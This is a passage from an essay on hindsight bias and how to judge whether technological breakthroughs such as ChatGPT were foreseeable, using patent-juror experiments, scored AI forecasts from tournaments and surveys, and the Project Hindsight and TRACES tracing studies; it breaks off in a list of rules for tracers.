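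In *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016), Mandel describes a series of experiments he ran with people acting as jurors. He chose easily understood inventions from real patent disputes. Everyone read about the field, the existing products and the problem the inventor was trying to solve. One group then judged whether a solution would have been obvious. The other group made the same judgement after reading one more sentence that revealed the invention.

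Thirty-four percent of the people who did not know the invention thought a product for teaching baseball was obvious, compared with 71% of those who knew it. For a new fishing lure, the figures were 23% and 54%. These gaps are not directly comparable with Fischhoff's much smaller gap of 10.8 points, because Fischhoff's students gave probabilities and Mandel's jurors answered yes or no. A modest change of mind can reverse a yes-or-no answer if the person was near the threshold between the two.

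The experiments show clearly that knowing the invention changes people's judgment of whether it was obvious, but they don't show which judgment was correct. Mandel's participants were not lure designers, so some of the 77% who did not call the lure obvious before they knew what it was may have underestimated what a skilled designer would come up with. In the same article he describes an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythm of well-known tunes and expected listeners to recognise half of them, but listeners recognised only 3%. People find it hard to imagine knowing less than they do, and Mandel argues that it must be even harder to imagine having more training.

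American courts developed several remedies for hindsight, and Mandel tested the main ones:

- Judges can warn jurors about the bias and instruct them to avoid it.
- Under the Supreme Court's 1966 decision in Graham v. John Deere, the decision-maker first establishes what already existed, how the invention differs from it and what skill was normal in the field, and only then decides whether the invention was obvious.
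- The Federal Circuit, the court that hears most patent appeals, required evidence of some teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine earlier ideas in the way the inventor did.

None of these significantly reduced the bias. The first of the studies, *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006), also found that indirect evidence about an invention, which lawyers call secondary considerations, did not eliminate it.

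In KSR v. Teleflex (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a rigid version of the Federal Circuit's test for obviousness. Mandel (2008) criticised the Court for recognising hindsight bias but doing too little about it. Holte and Sichelman (2019), in *Cycles of Obviousness*, compared decisions from before and after the case and found that courts held inventions obvious substantially more often afterwards. The increase was greater in the lower courts than in the Federal Circuit. By 2016, according to Mandel, the courts had moved back towards their earlier pattern.

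Not everyone agrees that the old test was worth keeping. In *Obviousness of Inventions* (2008), Durie and Lemley argue that courts had applied the rules against hindsight too rigidly and reached results "that defied common sense", including the Federal Circuit's ruling in the pedal case. They would rather courts ask what scientists would actually have thought and done. In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, an earlier study published while the Supreme Court was considering the pedal case, Mandel found no sign that the test led people to call obvious inventions non-obvious. He also did not find that it reduced hindsight bias in the way its supporters claimed.

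Their disagreement is useful for the history of technology because it shows that people can overcorrect for hindsight and end up calling everything unforeseeable. By mid-1940, a physicist who followed the literature had good reason to think an atomic bomb was possible, and a historian who denied this out of caution would be wrong.

Mandel's preferred remedy is to split a patent trial so that jurors consider obviousness before they hear what the inventor made, a proposal discussed in 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006). This can't work with a judge, who already knows the case. Mandel later proposed a similar split at the Patent Office. It is mostly too late to try this with ChatGPT, but a researcher could still give engineers from another field the papers that preceded a less famous AI system and ask what they would expect next.

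Hindsight bias may be worst where the original uncertainty was greatest. Tan's *The Road Not Taken* (2023) studied real patent applications, including applicants' objections to examiners who had called their inventions obvious. In an unfamiliar area of technology, inventors have many possible approaches and little to guide them. Once one approach has succeeded, Tan argues, evaluators find it hard to see why anyone would have preferred another, so they are more likely to overestimate how obvious the invention was. Large language models fit this description well, because researchers had little experience to help them predict how good very large models would be until they had trained some.

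### How to go back to before the event

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of the work that followed Fischhoff's paper, reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against the bias either. Roese and Vohs report that an early meta-analysis found less bias among experts, but that the 2004 one, which covered more studies and defined expertise more strictly, found no relation.

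The best-supported way to reduce hindsight bias is to consider the alternatives. In a 1988 study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians learned a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, and then which one was correct. Some also gave a reason why each diagnosis might have been true, which reduced their hindsight bias but did not remove it. Other researchers have had similar results with accountants, legal judgements and political analysis. Roese and Vohs call the method consistently effective. Blank and colleagues are more cautious. They say such methods have sometimes worked, but that reducing the bias by much usually takes great effort.

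An investigator can build this into a procedure for judging whether a breakthrough was foreseeable:

1. Choose a date before the breakthrough.
2. Read only documents written by that date.
3. List the rival outcomes that people at the time took seriously.
4. For each rival, write down how it could have won, using only those documents.

To test the claim that neural networks were bound to win the ImageNet contest in 2012, an investigator can list the outcomes that were still possible on 31 December 2011. Programs might have kept relying on features designed by hand, such as particular patterns of edges, because such programs had won the contest in 2010 and 2011 and researchers were still improving them. Larger collections of pictures might also have helped simpler learning methods so much that nobody needed large neural networks, since Li's argument for more data did not depend on neural networks.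 The actual outcome required someone to train a large network on that data with graphics chips, and Peddie reports that the winning team used two chips made for gaming. After listing these possibilities, the investigator may still think that neural networks were the favourite, but will find it harder to say that they were bound to win.

An investigator who searches old papers for "neural network" will mostly find work on neural networks, so it is better to read a whole volume of conference papers from 2011, including the work that led nowhere. The experimental evidence is stronger for listing alternatives than for reading old documents, which, according to the 2025 review, only might help.

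The procedure must also be able to show that a breakthrough was foreseeable. If the investigator cannot make any rival outcome convincing from the documents, it may have been. The procedure still allows people to learn from the outcome. Roese and Vohs point out that knowledge gained in hindsight is useful for present and future decisions, but that it is an error to use it to judge what somebody should have known earlier. The success of ChatGPT is a good reason to expect more from larger models now, but a poor reason to call someone foolish for having doubted them in 2019.

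Considering alternatives can also backfire. In several experiments, people who explained two ways an event could have turned out differently showed less hindsight bias. People who had to think of ten found it difficult, took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely, and showed more bias. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives.

To counter hindsight, describing a different outcome works better than imagining a change to one cause of the real one. An example is a 2022 in which the best chatbots were still experimental systems that only researchers could use. "ChatGPT would never have existed if OpenAI had run out of money" works less well, because it presents OpenAI's money as the explanation and leaves everything else in place. Similarly, imagining that an athlete would have won if she had trained harder draws attention to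 her training as the reason she lost, and makes the defeat look more inevitable.

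## Checking what was foreseen against dated forecasts

Listing alternatives helps an investigator imagine what people thought before a breakthrough, but a dated forecast is a direct record of it. Unlike people's memories of their predictions about Nixon's trips, a probability written down in 2022 doesn't change with the outcome. To use a forecast, an investigator has to find it, check the exact wording of the question, and score it.

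Forecasts about AI are fairly easy to find. Research groups have run tournaments and expert panels on it for several years, and the website Metaculus collects predictions from anyone. The date of a forecast matters, though. In late 2024, the 15 people who had answered Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* gave a median date of November 2025. AI systems first reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, in July 2025. Judging by that forecast, the result surprised hardly anyone, but forecasters in 2022 had thought it very unlikely.

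### Reading the question

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. The survey asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" in 2030 to describe AI progress, meaning AI that can compete with and surpass the best human minds. The average answer was 23%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which presented the first results, reported this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030.

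The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the difference matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 20% to report it wrongly if it doesn't. She should then expect 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, of the panel to choose "rapid". One participating superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question. The institute corrected its wording but defended asking about the panel, saying it could later check the answers. Nobody can now tell which question each expert had in mind, so the 23% is a poor record of what they believed about AI.

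### Surprise in bits

A forecaster's surprise at an event can be measured in bits as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability they gave it. An event given a 50% chance carries one bit of surprise, the same as a fair coin landing heads, and an event given a 25% chance carries two, the same as two heads in a row. Each halving of the probability adds a bit. An event the forecaster thought certain carries none.

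If a forecaster gives an event a 2.3% chance and it happens, the surprise is log₂(1/0.023), or about 5.4 bits, slightly more than for five heads in a row. For a forecaster who gave it 8.6%, the surprise is about 3.5 bits. The gap of 1.9 bits corresponds to the ratio between the two probabilities, so the event favours the second forecaster over the first by 3.7 to 1.

Many tournaments use the Brier score instead. For a yes-or-no question, this is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so the worst possible score is 1. If the event happens, the 2.3% forecast scores 0.95 and the 8.6% forecast scores 0.84. The Brier score therefore differs little between two people who both thought an event unlikely, even when one thought it almost four times as likely as the other. Scoring in bits separates them clearly, but a forecast of zero gets an infinite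 penalty if the event happens.

A single surprise does not show that somebody forecasts badly. A person who gives each of 43 unrelated events a 2.3% chance should expect about one of them to happen. To judge a forecaster, an investigator therefore needs a set of forecasts, including those for events that didn't happen.

### The tournament that ended a month before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, so the forecasts were complete before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants included specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential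 risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute scored those questions in a review that September and summarised it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Three of the AI questions concerned benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result AI systems reached, and the surprise calculated from that probability.

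| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% (2.2 bits) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% (2.0 bits) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% (1.2 bits) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% (3.5 bits) | 2.3% (5.4 bits) |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress on all four, and the superforecasters were further off each time. The benchmark results surprised the experts only mildly, about as much as a coin landing heads twice in a row, but the Olympiad result shocked them.

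The rapid improvement of language models probably lies behind most of the four results, and someone who underestimated it would go wrong on every question at once. The probabilities therefore can't simply be multiplied together. If the results were unrelated, the chance of getting all four would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. If instead a system good enough for Olympiad gold was sure to do well on the other tests, the chance of all four would be the chance of the gold alone, 8.6% or 2.3%. The four results are therefore stronger evidence than one failed forecast but a good deal weaker than four independent ones.

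The participants did not underestimate technological progress in general, and they were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon removal. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast of the 2024 cost was 4.50 dollars a kilogram and the experts' was 3.50, but the actual cost was 7.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were further off on both, but across all the scored questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

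Individual participants also did no better than two mechanical rules, predicting no change and continuing the existing trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A good overall score on such questions doesn't show that somebody can foresee a breakthrough.

In 2021, Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for several benchmarks, and *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that progress on MATH was much faster than predicted. In July 2022, while the tournament was under way, he recorded his own forecasts for June 2023, which he later scored in *AI forecasting two years in*. When the answer to a question is a number, a forecaster gives a spread of possible values, and the investigator finds where in that spread the outcome fell. The MATH result fell at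 his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, both close to the middle. So one informed person did anticipate the next step, though he was forecasting only a year ahead and had the earlier miss to learn from.

### A Millennium problem by 2040

In August and September 2025 the expert panel considered a much harder target. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each for solving seven great unsolved problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the others, or substantially assist in solving it. The 277 experts who answered gave median probabilities of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

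Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and its partners might solve one of the Millennium problems within a year and a half. Those who gave low probabilities tended to argue that known techniques can solve Olympiad problems but not Millennium problems. One of them cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from anything serious on the Millennium problems.

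On 20 November 2026, fourteen months after the survey closed, the mathematician Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that the conjecture limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day. Alpöge said that he guided the search and that Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

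The median expert had given only a 10% chance that the proof would arrive by the end of 2027. When it did, the surprise was 3.3 bits. The 60% for 2040 shows that the experts expected AI to get there eventually, but they were wrong about how soon.

However, the question is still open under the panel's own rules. The answer becomes "yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution and five specialists then judge that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) notes that the proof still awaits the Clay Institute's recognition. The institute also requires a proof to be published in a qualifying outlet and then waits at least two years. It took seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem already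 solved.

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster on the panel, noticed this rule when he made his own forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that it let him give 2027 only 2%. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median forecasts for 2030 were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, and he suspected that many of them had given less weight to Hassabis's statement than he did.

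The forecast for the end of 2027 will therefore almost certainly count as a "no", and the official score will make the median expert look slightly too optimistic. An investigator asking whether people foresaw the mathematics should ignore that score. Some experts gave low figures because of the two-year rule, not doubt about AI, so the 3.3 bits of surprise are probably too high as well. The 2030 forecast is a fairer guide because the rule affected it less. If the Clay Institute accepts the proof by then, the median expert's surprise will be 2.3 bits and Mayland's 1.3.

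Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has a stricter condition. The AI system must work independently, and its proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026 the median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 people. A proof that a mathematician guided does not meet that condition, so the 2035 forecast and the November proof concern different events.

### The panel's later forecasts

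Two other forecasts by the panel were met even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years ahead of the forecast, but the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. The 14% forecast meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. The earlier leading models had solved one problem each, but together they had solved three different ones, so the field as a whole had moved from three to five.

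Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of that year. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and the best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that the experts expected by the end of the year had therefore been reported within three weeks of the survey opening.

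The same survey repeated a question from the panel's first round about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panel members rated AI on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the ratings of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

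This revision is weaker evidence of surprise than the missed forecasts. People who learn something new should change their minds. Among these participants, 11% moved down by more than a level, compared with 15% who moved up. But a forecaster who has used all the available evidence should be about as likely to revise up as down. If the panel keeps raising its estimates in later rounds, that will suggest it has been underestimating AI.

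### A survey that got the benchmarks about right

Not every group of forecasters was too cautious. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people on how AI would progress during 2025 (*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
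|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
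| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were close on two benchmarks, somewhat high on one and low on two. They were too low by almost half on revenue, and about three times too high on public concern, which the organisers call salience. People were also most overconfident about revenue. Some respondents gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. These ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-Bench Verified, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

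Part of the revenue error came from the starting figure. The survey quoted a total that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. But respondents mainly misjudged the growth. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

These respondents are a poor guide to what experts in general expected. Most had come through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half believed that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI says they were probably more optimistic about rapid progress than almost anyone else. Their optimism makes their mistake about revenue more striking and their success in forecasting benchmarks less so. They were also forecasting only a year ahead, and some answered after OpenAI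 had announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast for FrontierMath was too low before the announcement and too high after it.

Forecasts of OSWorld scores are also difficult to check. The benchmark's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the score at the end of that year does not measure quite the same thing as the score people were forecasting from.

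### Did insiders know better?

If progress in AI had been obvious to people close to it, they should have forecast it better than everyone else. The evidence that they did is patchy. In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts did better than the superforecasters on all four AI results, but still gave those results less than an even chance. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later.

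Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting very fast progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 in that survey, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. These are good results, but they cover only the staff who took part and chose to publish their names. All three also predicted too much progress on at least one benchmark. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting who came third, reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about the benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. In January 2026 she forecast the longest software task AI would manage by the end of the year, and by early March her forecast was clearly too low, as she explains in the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

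Hassabis came closer than the panel on the Millennium problems. Alpöge's proof appeared about four months after the period Hassabis had named, though it was on a different problem from the one Hassabis's company was reportedly working on, and it used another company's model. But the heads of AI companies make many confident predictions, and an investigator who picks out the one that nearly came true is making the hindsight error this method should prevent.

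Experts were surprised too, though less than the public. Most of them had thought the results possible but expected them later. The educated members of the public whom the institute tested on the 2022 questions scored far below the tournament's participants, and the public on the 2025 panel expected slower progress than the experts on most questions. Specialists in 2022 gave Olympiad gold by 2025 a probability of 8.6%, so the evidence available then did not make it look inevitable. Steinhardt's forecasts are evidence against the claim that nobody saw such things coming, as is the quarter of the panel who gave AI at least an even chance on a Millennium problem by 2030.

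These forecasts are mostly about test scores, which limits what they can show about ChatGPT. ChatGPT startled newcomers in 2022 because millions of people wanted to use it. The closest thing to a forecast of that demand is the revenue question in the 2025 survey. The answers were among the largest misses, even though they came from some of the most optimistic forecasters, two years after ChatGPT had shown how quickly people would take it up.

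## Deciding where a trace starts and how far back it goes

To find out whether a technology's ideas came from earlier ones, which forecasts can't show, researchers can do a tracing study. The study starts from the finished technology and works back to the research events behind it. A research event is one identifiable piece of work that contributed to the technology, such as an experiment or the first working version of a part.

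The result of a trace depends heavily on four choices researchers make before they look at any evidence. One is the end product, since a trace of ChatGPT will differ from a trace of language models in general. Another is the unit they count, which might be a research event, a published paper or a component. They also need a cut-off date, or the trace of any electronic device would run back to the first experiments with static electricity. Finally, they have to decide what counts as a contribution. If they include general knowledge, such as a physics equation found in every engineering textbook, they will get a very different list than if they count only work done with the end product in mind.

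In the 1960s two American government agencies made these choices differently. They asked much the same question, how much useful technology owes to basic research (research done to understand something rather than to solve a practical problem), and got nearly opposite answers.

### Project Hindsight

In July 1965 the US Department of Defense began Project Hindsight, a study of what its research spending had bought. The name is unrelated to hindsight bias, which Fischhoff described in 1975. The final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969), sets out the method and results.

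Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers examined 20 military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, two sea mines, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. Where they could, they compared each system with the one it replaced and looked for science or technology that the older one lacked. They asked the engineers who had used each new idea where it came from, then asked the people those engineers named, and so on until they reached the originators.

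The teams counted events. An event ran from a new idea to the first demonstration that it could work, and had to be short enough for a single manager to have overseen it. Each team spent about three months on a system. Together they documented 710 events, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a more exhaustive search would have found. The whole study took about 40 person-years, or roughly $6 million at 2019 staff costs.

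For technology, the cut-off was about 1945. If the older system had already used a cruder version of the idea, the team went back only as far as that system's development. For science, the teams accepted some events from as early as 1935.

They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Even in the scientific events, the researcher had nearly always been working on a known practical problem. A summary published in 1967 put undirected science at 0.3% of all events, or about two of the 710. Researchers had aimed at the needs of a particular system in 61% of the events and at a general technical need in 27%. The remaining 12% covered commercial products, basic research and cases where the purpose was unclear.

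Comparing a system with an older one leaves out the technology they share. The M-102 howitzer was much lighter than its predecessor and had about 40% more range, and the team attributed these gains to five to seven events, including better steel, welded aluminium and improvements to the propellant. They had no reason to trace gunpowder or the rifled barrel, because the older howitzer had those too.

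To check whether their method gave stable results, two of the teams traced the Mark 46 torpedo separately. One examined almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the other team's. The two lists were very similar in who had paid for the work, who had done it and what it had cost. This is good evidence that investigators who follow the same rules will get similar results, but it isn't evidence that the rules were right, since both teams used the same cut-off.

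### TRACES

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, had reason to dislike this result. A draft circulated to federal agencies in 1966 said that recent undirected science had made a "very small" contribution to the systems studied. After the Foundation and another federal science office raised concerns, the Defense Department rewrote the passage to say that recent science had contributed most when researchers had a practical aim.

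The Foundation also commissioned a study of its own from the Illinois Institute of Technology. This was TRACES, short for Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science. Its teams followed five innovations:

- the contraceptive pill
- the electron microscope
- the video tape recorder
- magnetic ferrites, the ceramic compounds that early computers used for memory
- matrix isolation, a way of studying unstable chemicals by trapping them in a frozen solid

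They set no 20-year limit, and some of their events date from the 1850s. The trace of ferrites begins with research on crystal chemistry in 1895. It then covers work on telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, done in company laboratories and public institutions around the world, with gaps of many years. Events are most frequent in the 1930s, and the trace ends with the first commercial use of ferrites in computers in the early 1950s.

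The TRACES teams sorted events into non-mission research (done to gain knowledge without special regard for its use), mission-oriented research (done for a specific application) and development. About 70% of the events were non-mission research. Most of this research was done long before the innovation appeared, as the next table shows.

| Years before the innovation | Non-mission events already complete | Mission-oriented events already complete |
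|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

### Why the answers differed

The TRACES figures give a rough estimate of how much the cut-off matters. Of every 100 TRACES events, 70 are non-mission. A cut-off 20 years before the innovation removes 70% of these, leaving 21, and removes 38% of the mission-oriented events. If the other 30 events were all mission-oriented, 19 would remain, and the non-mission share would fall from 70% to 53%. If they were all development work, which comes late, nearly all 30 would remain, and the share would fall to about 41%. The true share would be somewhere in between.

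Hindsight's window was often shorter than 20 years. The Bullpup missile, for example, went into production in 1958, 13 years after 1945. The same calculation with a 10-year cut-off gives a non-mission share of between 26% and 48%.

A Hindsight-style cut-off could therefore have ended basic research's majority in TRACES, but the share would still have been far above 0.3%. It would also have been well above 12%, the most that Hindsight's sorting by purpose could allow, so something else must explain the rest of the gap.

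The choice of end product probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The TRACES teams followed things that had not existed before and ended each trace when the innovation was introduced, so their trace of the video recorder leaves out any engineering that improved it later. Hindsight's teams mostly started from improved versions of things that already existed, so their traces left out the research that had made the first versions possible. They knew this mattered, and remarked that a study of the first atomic bomb would have looked different, because the bomb apparently came from a fairly small number of very significant events involving Einstein, Fermi and a few other physicists.

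The two studies also sorted events differently. Hindsight's teams followed a detailed written scheme that counted both developing a new material for some function and showing that an untried concept worked as technology. In TRACES, the researchers on each innovation classified their own events, using looser definitions. If a chemist made a new magnetic ceramic partly out of curiosity and partly because a telephone company might want it, the work could be classified either way. Nobody appears to have applied one study's rules to the other's cases, which would show how much each choice contributed to their different results.

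### What critics said

Letters to the journal *Science* soon attacked Hindsight for not looking back far enough. The study's own results support this criticism. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reported that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A cut-off at 1945 was bound to miss much of the slower work. The Office accepted that its findings allowed no valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research.

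It also reported that fewer than 16% of the technological events drew on science done since 1935. The others applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or needed no scientific explanation. Engineers were using Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations all the time, but these were too old to count.

Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the National Science Foundation, objected that Hindsight gave every event the same weight. It counted the transistor as one event among hundreds, although the transistor changed what almost every later weapon could do. The Office replied that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other components were still large and leaky and the power came from lead batteries. This shows that the missile needed all of its parts, but some parts are much easier to replace than others. If one design of capacitor had failed,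 engineers might have found another within months, but they had no obvious substitute for the transistor.

TRACES has had less scrutiny, but Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, calls the Foundation's studies "very unscientific" and says the Foundation used them to discredit Hindsight's results in advance. Lane's suspicion is reasonable, since the Foundation commissioned TRACES in response to a result that threatened its case for funding. But the Defense Department had an interest too. Its teams found that it had paid directly for about 85% of the events, and the preface to the final report uses the department's dominant share as a reason to keep asking for research money.

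A 2019 reassessment of both studies defended the short window. Hindsight's charts show steadily fewer events the further back they go beyond about five years before a system's development. The reassessment argued that if the cut-off had excluded a large body of relevant work, the number of events should have been rising towards the cut-off.

This point is fair for the systems Hindsight studied, but it isn't decisive. Older events were harder to find because the teams depended on old files and people's memories. The rules also required them to stop at the older system whenever it had used a version of the same idea. In TRACES, non-mission research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so finding few events near the cut-off doesn't prove that there were none before it.

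The reassessment also predicted that a repeat of Hindsight in 2014, even with a 50-year window, would again find that basic science plays only a small part once an engineered system exists. Nobody has done that study. The reassessment's broader conclusion is more convincing. It held that the two studies complement each other because one examined the origin of new kinds of product and the other the improvement of existing ones. ChatGPT could be described as a new kind of product or as an improved language model, and anyone who traces its origins without saying which will get a muddled answer.

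### Later tracing studies

Researchers at the US National Defense University repeated the exercise for the Army between 2004 and 2006, under the name Project Hindsight Revisited. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) draws on their studies of the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. They followed each weapon from conceptual design to full production, a narrower span than the original study covered, and renamed the unit a "critical technology event". *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (Lyons, Chait and Long, 2006) compares the four weapons with the original findings and recommends ways for the Army to manage its research. The narrow span suits that purpose, because an Army manager can influence a tank's development but not the physics of the previous century.

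The National Institutes of Health, which funds most of the US government's medical research, has long used tracing studies to show that the work it supports leads to useful technologies. Onken, Miklos and Aragon (2020), in *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks*, say that the main drawback of such studies is the labour they take. They used digital records, including citations between papers, to save some of that labour.

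They also worked forward from research that one of the institutes had funded in the late 1970s and early 1980s, looking for what came of it. This helps guard against hindsight because it can turn up grants that produced nothing, which a trace that begins with a successful drug would miss. But a trace that begins with one institute's grants can't give a full account of where any one drug came from, because other funders will have paid for part of the work.

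### A made-up example

Suppose a company launches a pocket alarm for carbon monoxide in 2020, and a tracer finds ten events behind it.

| Year | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | A chemist notices that a metal oxide conducts electricity better when gas touches it | Basic |
| 1975 | A physicist publishes a theory of electric charge on oxide surfaces | Basic |
| 1981 | Researchers studying crystals grow the oxide as a thin film | Basic |
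| 1986 | A mining company tests oxide beads as gas detectors | Directed |
| 1991 | Chemists explain why damp air changes the oxide's behaviour | Basic |
| 1996 | A university laboratory makes oxide wires a few millionths of a millimetre thick | Basic |
| 2004 | A physicist measures electrical noise in very thin wires | Basic |
| 2009 | A company prints oxide wires on a chip | Directed |
| 2014 | Engineers design a circuit that runs for a year on a small battery | Directed |
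| 2018 | The alarm's maker develops a filter that keeps out cooking fumes | Directed |

The share of basic research in the alarm's history depends on the cut-off, even though the history itself doesn't change. With a cut-off of 20 years, the tracer counts only the last four events. One of them is basic research, so the share is 25%, and the alarm seems to be mostly the work of company engineers. The share rises to 50% with a cut-off of 30 years. With a cut-off of 50 years, all ten events count and six are basic research, so the share is 60%.

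The other choices can change the answer just as easily. Suppose the chip project of 2009 produced four patents and the tracer counts each one as an event. The trace then has 13 events over 50 years and the basic share drops to 46%, so basic research loses its majority again. If the agency that paid for the wires in 1996 turns out to have been hoping for gas sensors, the tracer might reclassify that event as directed, which would bring the original 60% down to 50%.

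The tracer could instead start from the company's 2023 model, which differs from the first only in having a better battery circuit. Under Hindsight's rule of tracing only what is new, the trace would then leave out the oxide, whatever the cut-off, because the first model already used it.

The example also shows that the age of a technology's oldest ancestor is a poor guide to whether it came from nowhere, because any technology has old ancestors if you trace it back far enough. People who say that AI was seventy years in the making have chosen a cut-off, usually without saying so, as have people who say it began with ChatGPT.

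### Rules to write down first

A tracer can't avoid these choices, but can make them before seeing which answer they favour. It helps to write down the following:

1. **The end product and its date.** Say whether the trace covers everything in the product or only what it added to an earlier one.
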